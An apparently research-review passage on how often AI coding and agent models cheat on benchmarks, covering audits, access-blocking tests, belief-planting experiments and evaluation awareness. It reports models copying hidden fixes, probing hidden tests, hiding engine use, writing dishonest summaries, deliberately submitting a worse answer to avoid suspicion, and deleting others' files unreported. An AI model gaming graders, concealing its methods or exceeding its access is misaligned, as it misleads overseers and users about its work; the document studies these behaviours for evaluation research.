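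A more direct test would give weak and strong models solvable and impossible versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available, and count every attempt to cheat, including failed ones. If stronger models cheated less only on the solvable versions, the likely reason would be that they are better at programming. If they also tried to cheat less often on the impossible versions, programming skill could not explain the decline, but training against cheating might.

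## Audits of cheating across successive model releases

Most benchmarks have no hidden second set of tests, so a score alone doesn't show whether an agent solved the tasks or cheated. Auditors can find out by reading the record of a run, which lists what the agent read, ran and wrote. Developers use the same few benchmarks for each new model, so audits can also track cheating from one release to the next.

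### How auditors judge a pass

In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies benchmarks and training data, audited 3,810 passing runs for cheating (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). The runs came from 29 groups, each combining one model with one of five benchmarks. A program scanned every record for warning signs, such as searches through a project's stored history. An AI judge then read the record and labelled the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation. An unearned pass does not show the skill that the task was meant to test, perhaps because the grader missed a mistake. A violation also required evidence showing how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade.

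For example, one agent that had to write tests for a software project committed a violation by finding and copying the project's own published tests. Another agent did not earn its pass, because it attributed details about a work of art to a web page that did not contain them. But nothing showed that it had invented the details to satisfy the grader.

A second AI judge challenged each verdict. It looked for violations in passes the first judge had accepted and for weak evidence against passes the first judge had rejected. If the two judges disagreed, another model decided. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

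Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%), but people who accept most passes will often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When they used all three labels, the researchers agreed on 31 runs, and the AI judges gave the same label to all 31. But these were the clear cases, and with so few of them, the judges could be wrong about as many as 9% of such runs.

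### A steep rise and a steep fall

The largest changes occurred on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix real problems in open-source software. For each developer, Luo and colleagues compared the two older models on tasks that both passed, and judged the newest model on those of the same tasks that it also passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
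| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15% to 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60% to 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4% to 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59% to 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

The rise for the Claude models is probably steeper than it looks. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt broke the rules. If Opus 4.7's attempts were independent and all passed, a rate of 24% over three attempts would mean about 9% for a single attempt.

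The fall is harder to measure because the audit covers only tasks that a model passed. If a model copied a published fix and its successor tries to solve the problem honestly but fails, the task drops out of the successor's figures instead of counting as honest behaviour. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues therefore recalculated Fable 5's cheating rate on only the 36 tasks that both models passed. It was 66.7%, compared with 11.1% for Fable 5.1, so the change in tasks explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

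Another way to avoid the problem is to count every task the models attempted, including those they failed. The figures below come from the audit's full counts, with violations and other unearned passes combined.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | Earned the pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 94% | 63% | 31 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 74% | 19% | 56 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 51% | 46% | 6 points |
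| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

Fable 5.1 scored 23 points lower than Fable 5 but had more than twice as many legitimate passes. Anyone choosing between them by score would have picked Fable 5, which cheated more.

GPT-5.1 had only two violations, but its gap was already 30 points because another 29 of its passes were also unearned, though they lacked clear evidence of deliberate cheating. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew by 40 points, much less than the 66-point rise in violations. Both models passed all 104 tasks, so the sample may have favoured tasks that they were known to pass, and the pass rates are a poor guide to general ability.

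This gap also differs somewhat from the gap between rated and actual helpfulness. A copied fix usually works, and a user with that exact problem might be glad to have it. But the score overstates how well the model would solve new problems, for which nobody has published a fix.

### Settings that changed between runs

Luo and colleagues used records from earlier evaluations run under different conditions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Claude models ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in another program, SWE-agent, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the two companies. The agents' access to the internet and to each project's history also varied between groups.

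That variation matters because most of the fall was in one kind of violation, the unauthorised use of reference solutions or other hidden answers. Across the five benchmarks, these violations fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. If the later runs blocked access to the answers, even a model just as prone to cheating would have had few violations. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

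An audit of passing runs also misses most failed attempts to cheat. According to Rogero, in March 2026 Anthropic found 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key to a web-search benchmark. Only two succeeded, and the other 16 would not have been violations under Scale AI's rules.

On the other four benchmarks, violations were much rarer:

| Benchmark | Anthropic models, older to newer | OpenAI models, older to newer |
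|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (using online tools) | 0% → 0% → 0.3% | 0.5% → 3.8% → 0% |
| SWE Atlas (writing tests) | 4% → 10% → 2% | 0% → 4.2% → 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Opus: 1.5% → 4.5%; Fable: 1.5% → 3.0% | 1.3% → 12.8% → 0% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 9.5% → 9.5% | 12.5% → 4.2% |

For OpenAI, cheating also fell on benchmarks other than SWE-Bench Pro, and the falls on MCP Atlas and Terminal-Bench are probably too large to be chance. For Anthropic, the only other fall was on SWE Atlas, where the older models had three attempts per task and Fable 5.1 had one. Fable 5.1 passed nine fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than Fable 5. Fable 5 had cheated on only one task there, so less cheating can explain at most one of those nine, and Fable 5.1 may have run under less favourable conditions.

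### What happens when auditors block the shortcut

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, ran a more direct test by comparing the same model with and without access to the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how an AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being shown which had passed. The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the web.

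Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked almost all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its original successes used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55 points of its score, but the restrictions lowered it by only 14. The model could probably have solved roughly three quarters of those problems itself. A high cheating rate can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a score depends on cheating. This helps explain how Fable 5.1 could stop most of its cheating and still earn more passes.

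Jain ran several releases both ways on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers more programming languages. These are the results at each model's highest tested effort:

| Model | Score with open access | Score with access blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
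| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by about 15 points and the blocked score by 6. Later Claude models were better programmers, but most of the apparent improvement depended on open access. Some of that access may have been legitimate, such as using the internet to read documentation.

This is some of the better evidence for the exploitation prediction, because Jain controlled access, which Luo and colleagues could not do. But the GPT models show no such rise. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest difference on SWE-Bench Pro (20.7 points), but it scored well below Opus 4.8 with or without access. On the multilingual benchmark, the difference for Opus 4.8 alone rose from 4.0 points at medium effort to 9.1 at maximum effort.

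Blocking one way to cheat may leave others open. Luo and colleagues blocked access to the history in one SWE-Bench Pro task, but in one of seven new attempts, a model found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere. After they removed the copy, no model reached the protected material in the next attempts. In another task, which asked for a digital model of an industrial robot, three AI models had originally found a published description online. With the internet blocked, only Fable 5 passed honestly, in one of its three attempts.

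### Audits that rank models differently

Rogero reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 gained less than a point from open access. It either rarely looked for published fixes or rarely needed them, so the small gain doesn't show how it behaved on MirrorCode.

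In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
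|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, so cheating made the model's real ability very hard to measure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a different conclusion about the trend in July. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models on cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. An AI monitor looked for attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

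| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the three GPT models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods substantially affect how often a model cheats. Its rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

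When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. An auditor who relied on a model's own account or its written reasoning would therefore miss much of the cheating.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents face 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan therefore counts harmful ways of completing a task as cheating, as well as tricks that fool a grader.

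Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20, all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make many of the most capable models. So a difference between developers could again be mistaken for an effect of capability.

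Rogero's review, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September 2026, concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Its results on how often they cheat are mixed and tend to differ by developer. Cheating rates rose in Cursor's audit except among GPT models, and in ImpossibleBench except among Claude models. If capability were the main cause, it should have had a similar effect in both families.

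### More training on the same model

Some of the rise in cheating between releases may come from more reinforcement learning rather than greater capability. Rogero cites a February 2026 technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next by Alibaba's Qwen team, which plotted the model's scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without a block on known exploits. Rogero treats the result as some evidence that successful cheating during training makes later cheating more likely. When the block stopped the agents from using certain routes to the answers, they also looked for ways around it.

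The model and the task stay the same in this comparison, so it is evidence about optimisation pressure and rater quality, not capability.

### Why the fall does not decide between the predictions

Capability continued to rise while cheating fell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Outside testing supports this for cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models therefore do not inevitably cheat more in practice.

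However, the fall is weak evidence that stronger models cheat less because they understand people better. GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably better than GPT-5.1 at working out what a task's designers wanted, but it cheated far more on SWE-Bench Pro, so something else probably changed before Astra's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under ten weeks after METR published its findings about Sol on 26 June. Such a large, fast change looks more like the result of a specific fix or a difference in test conditions than a gradual effect of capability.

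Developers had good reasons to try to reduce cheating, because audits had drawn attention to it and in July OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Developers can remove exploitable tasks from training, penalise cheating or reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. Any of these could affect cheating more than greater capability does, whether greater capability increases or reduces it.

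Suppose an older model cheats on 40% of tasks. If greater capability alone would raise its successor's rate to 60%, but new training prevents 95% of that cheating, the successor cheats on 3% of tasks. If greater capability alone would instead lower the rate to 20%, and the new training prevents 85% of that cheating, the successor also cheats on 3%. An auditor would see the same fall from 40% to 3% in both cases, even though capability had opposite effects.

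The earlier rise is ambiguous for the same reason. Developers may have increased cheating by training longer on tasks with exploitable graders, or by letting agents work harder at run time. A rise followed by a fall is therefore plausible under either prediction. Data from more releases would not show which prediction is right unless auditors also knew how the training and test conditions had changed.

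A low rate may also mean that auditors are catching less of the cheating. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR warned that far fewer visible problems in a later model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra may not be reliable in other settings even if no failures were observed in testing, and lists signs that Astra knew it was being tested among the reasons for caution.

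## Tests of whether models follow the user's intent or the grader's preference

A model that cheats less may have learned to do what people want, or it may have learned that graders now punish cheating. Its score is the same in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. While the coin stays there, an agent that looks for coins and one that only runs right win equally often, so researchers have to move the coin to tell them apart.

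The equivalent test for a language model sets the grader's preference against the user's. In one case, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often the model follows the grader over the user.

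Prompts of this kind are also unreliable because a model may treat them as tests. When one prompt contrasted a grader's preferences with users', GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Siding with users in these cases is therefore weak evidence of loyalty to them.

### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

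Højmark and colleagues therefore create the conflict through training documents, using the two-copy method described earlier. They train each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, half about one party's coding preferences and half about another's. The parties are the grader, the users of AI models, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which is included as a control because it should matter little to a programmer. The preferences concern three harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

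The documents need to give the parties conflicting preferences because a model can follow one party's preference in order to please another. In an early version of the experiment, which planted only one party's preference at a time, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

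The grader gap introduced earlier subtracts one copy's rate from the other's. A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, however, so for most comparisons Højmark and colleagues use the odds:

$$\text{log-odds gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here *p*₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and *p*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. The 40-point gap between 70% and 30% in the earlier example is 1.7 in log-odds. Rates of 99% and 90% are only 9 points apart, but their gap in log-odds is larger, at 2.4, because the change in belief multiplies the odds by 11 instead of about 5.

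OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a reinforcement learning run that developed o3's capabilities without any safety training. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so training had not just made o3 more responsive to whatever the documents described. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the later checkpoints had learned the documents better, or recalled more of them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend.

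The rise was steep on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on programming exercises in which the model worked as an agent. Those exercises look more like the work people give to deployed models. The evidence there may be mixed because the copies recalled the planted facts less often, or because the exercises prompted less reasoning about grading.

### When honesty depends on the grader

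A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Log-odds gap |
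|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The third column shows how an ordinary honesty test could mislead. If both checkpoints believed the grader wanted honesty, the late one would break its promise less often than the early one (9% against 24%), and a tester would conclude that training had made o3 more honest. The second column shows the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

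To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the gap correctly showed whom each copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because it had learned its role least well.

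They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, although the planted documents never mentioned the tricks it had learned. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

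This is the most direct evidence so far that models can come to follow graders rather than people. If training had mainly taught o3 to serve people's intentions, the later checkpoints should have sided more with users and the leadership. But the trend comes from a single training run, and OpenAI released none of these checkpoints. Safety training might have reduced the gap, or it might only have taught the model what safety graders reward. The beliefs were also artificial, and the researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model would be hard to interpret.

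The trend also shows how a model changed with more reinforcement learning, not with greater size. The model became more capable as this optimisation pressure increased. Højmark and colleagues expect capability to add to the effect, since a model that understands its situation better can discover sooner that following the grader's preferences is rewarded.

### Asking for honest work in plain words

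In June 2025, METR also tested whether clearer instructions stop cheating. It added different instructions to a machine-learning task on which o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with no added instruction and in 95% when METR asked it to use the methods the user intended.

That is a difference of three runs. Even if the instruction did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. The test therefore does not show that asking for honest work backfires, but it does make a large improvement unlikely. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR suspects that the model could detect that the story was contrived.

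o3 could often say that its behaviour was unwanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. The ten "no" answers count against the intent-inference prediction, at least for o3.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, explains such answers differently. He argues that the part of a model that talks to people does not control the part that writes code, much as an ambassador may sincerely promise peace while the government at home prepares for war. If so, a model's later admission would be poor evidence of what guided its actions. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, a newer model, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve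 a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness of wrongdoing while it acts.

Instructions have worked better in a larger test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs under a neutral prompt and 8.5% under the strictest one. Some of that drop must come from models learning the rules, because the neutral prompt did not forbid looking up solutions online.

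But the strictest prompt also included a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. This made the grader's preference clear as well as the user's intent, so a model that follows either should stop cheating. The cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, contrary to both predictions, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so a few extra cases could be chance.

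### A chess game with an unclear rule

In November 2026, Hoang tested whether an apparent case of cheating was a misunderstanding (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*). Hoang told GPT-6 Astra in the prompt that this was an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against a strong program, and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

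Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning. The file did not mention engines. Astra read it at the start of all five new games, never used the engine, and lost every time. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and reran the five most promising ten times each. Astra never used the engine under three of these wordings. It used the engine in one of the ten games under the fourth and in three under the fifth.

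Someone who expects models to infer intent can argue that Astra took "your ability" to include the tools at hand, which is a natural reading for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. Once the meaning was clear, it gave up the only result that scored, which a model pursuing only the stated score would not have done. Someone who expects exploitation can reply that a model this capable should have understood the original request, that it chose the reading that let it win, and that it did not mention the engine. The definition may also have suggested that someone would check.

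Brendan Long objected in a comment on Hoang's post that an experimenter can try dozens of phrasings and see which one works, but a user needs to know before asking that the model will do what they mean. On this view, a model that needs the right wording to do what the user means has failed to infer their intent.

The samples are large enough to show that the wording mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance that all five games without an engine were played under the new prompt would be about 1 in 50,000. But the samples are too small to show that Astra had become reliable, since the true rate of engine use could still be as high as 45% with none in five games, and 26% with none in ten. These results cover only one task and one model.

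### Telling Fable 5.2 that a test measures behaviour

Also in November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the prompt of a task with a tempting shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line did not ask for honesty or describe a penalty.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Difference |
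|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points |

In earlier tests by the same author, models often kept cheating when they were obviously being tested. Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model whose cheating depends on being told.

Fable 5.2 also did very well on a benchmark of such tasks that the author's group is developing. It cheated in almost no runs in most environments and in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice, an experienced reviewer, at first thought the automated graders were wrong about the few cases they flagged, because the model's explanations sounded so honest. But the numbers in those explanations differed slightly from the ones in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

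Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws in its grading, where peralice had raised the target score to make honest success difficult. The model tuned its code to the test data and moved work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. peralice has the impression that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The table's comparison covers one added line in one environment, an obvious trap unlike normal work. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but its author changed the title after a comment by another reader, Tim Hua, made them less sure that this was true.

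The 27-point fall also has more than one possible explanation. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it expects someone to grade its conduct, which would be reward-seeking. It may instead have taken the line as a sign that the task was not a puzzle to be solved with a clever shortcut. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar with Gemini. It did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and it acted less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest.

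Telling the model that the user wants no shortcuts but that nobody will grade the result would help separate these explanations. If cheating fell just as much, misunderstanding would be the more likely cause.

### What developers find inside their models

Models do not always write down their thoughts about graders, so developers also look for signs of such thoughts in the network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system cards, report that a monitor found these signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although the prompts did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Digital Applied (2026) reports about 24% for Fable 5 in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, with about 6% of episodes actively exploitative. The choice of environments may explain much of the difference between the two models.

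Anthropic researchers altered Fable 5's internal activity to suppress its representation of a grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on that representation. This does not necessarily mean the model was cheating, since information about how a grader reads answers can also help a model format a correct one. Anthropic found that awareness of graders increased during training but was lower in settings that resembled real use.

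Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task on which Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but expected the answer key to reward it. The model sometimes gave the wrong answer to get the score, much like the human simulator in the vault example. Each such answer widens the gap between rated and actual helpfulness because the key marks it as correct.

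Awareness of being tested has also grown across releases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this awareness to have influenced a real choice in 32% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how behaviour changed, or by how much. The model might have chosen to avoid cheating, or merely to point out that the scenario looked fake. For Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic reports much more frequent remarks about being tested but "only modest behavioral effects".

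### Whether falling cheating rates still mean something

In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the models behave well only when they recognise a test, users may not benefit from that improvement.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cheated far less than their predecessors in Scale AI's audit, but awareness of the test is a less likely explanation than the changes in training or test conditions discussed earlier. Knowing about a test did not stop either model from cheating elsewhere. In peralice's test, Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often when told that someone was measuring its behaviour. Astra used the chess engine in every game after being told at the start of the prompt that this was an evaluation.

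Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in the same environment, 34% compared with 57%. According to Digital Applied, when Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions that had gone badly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Reward-seeking also does no harm where the grader's criteria match what people want.

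This defence is incomplete because reward-seeking can be limited to some kinds of task, which is how Højmark and colleagues treat it. Astra could have learned that graders of coding benchmarks look for copied fixes, without learning anything about chess engines.

The defence is also weaker for Fable 5.2, whose cheating did depend on the label. For example, it might recognise 80% of benchmark tasks as tests of behaviour but only 10% of users' tasks. If it cheated on 7% of the tasks it recognised and 34% of the rest, the benchmark would show a cheating rate of about 12%, while users would face a rate of about 31%. The two recognition rates are invented, and these tests plant more temptations to cheat than real work offers, but a benchmark score cannot rule out such a difference. Users are also badly placed to notice overclaiming, the fault that seemed no rarer in Fable 5.2 than in Opus 5.5.
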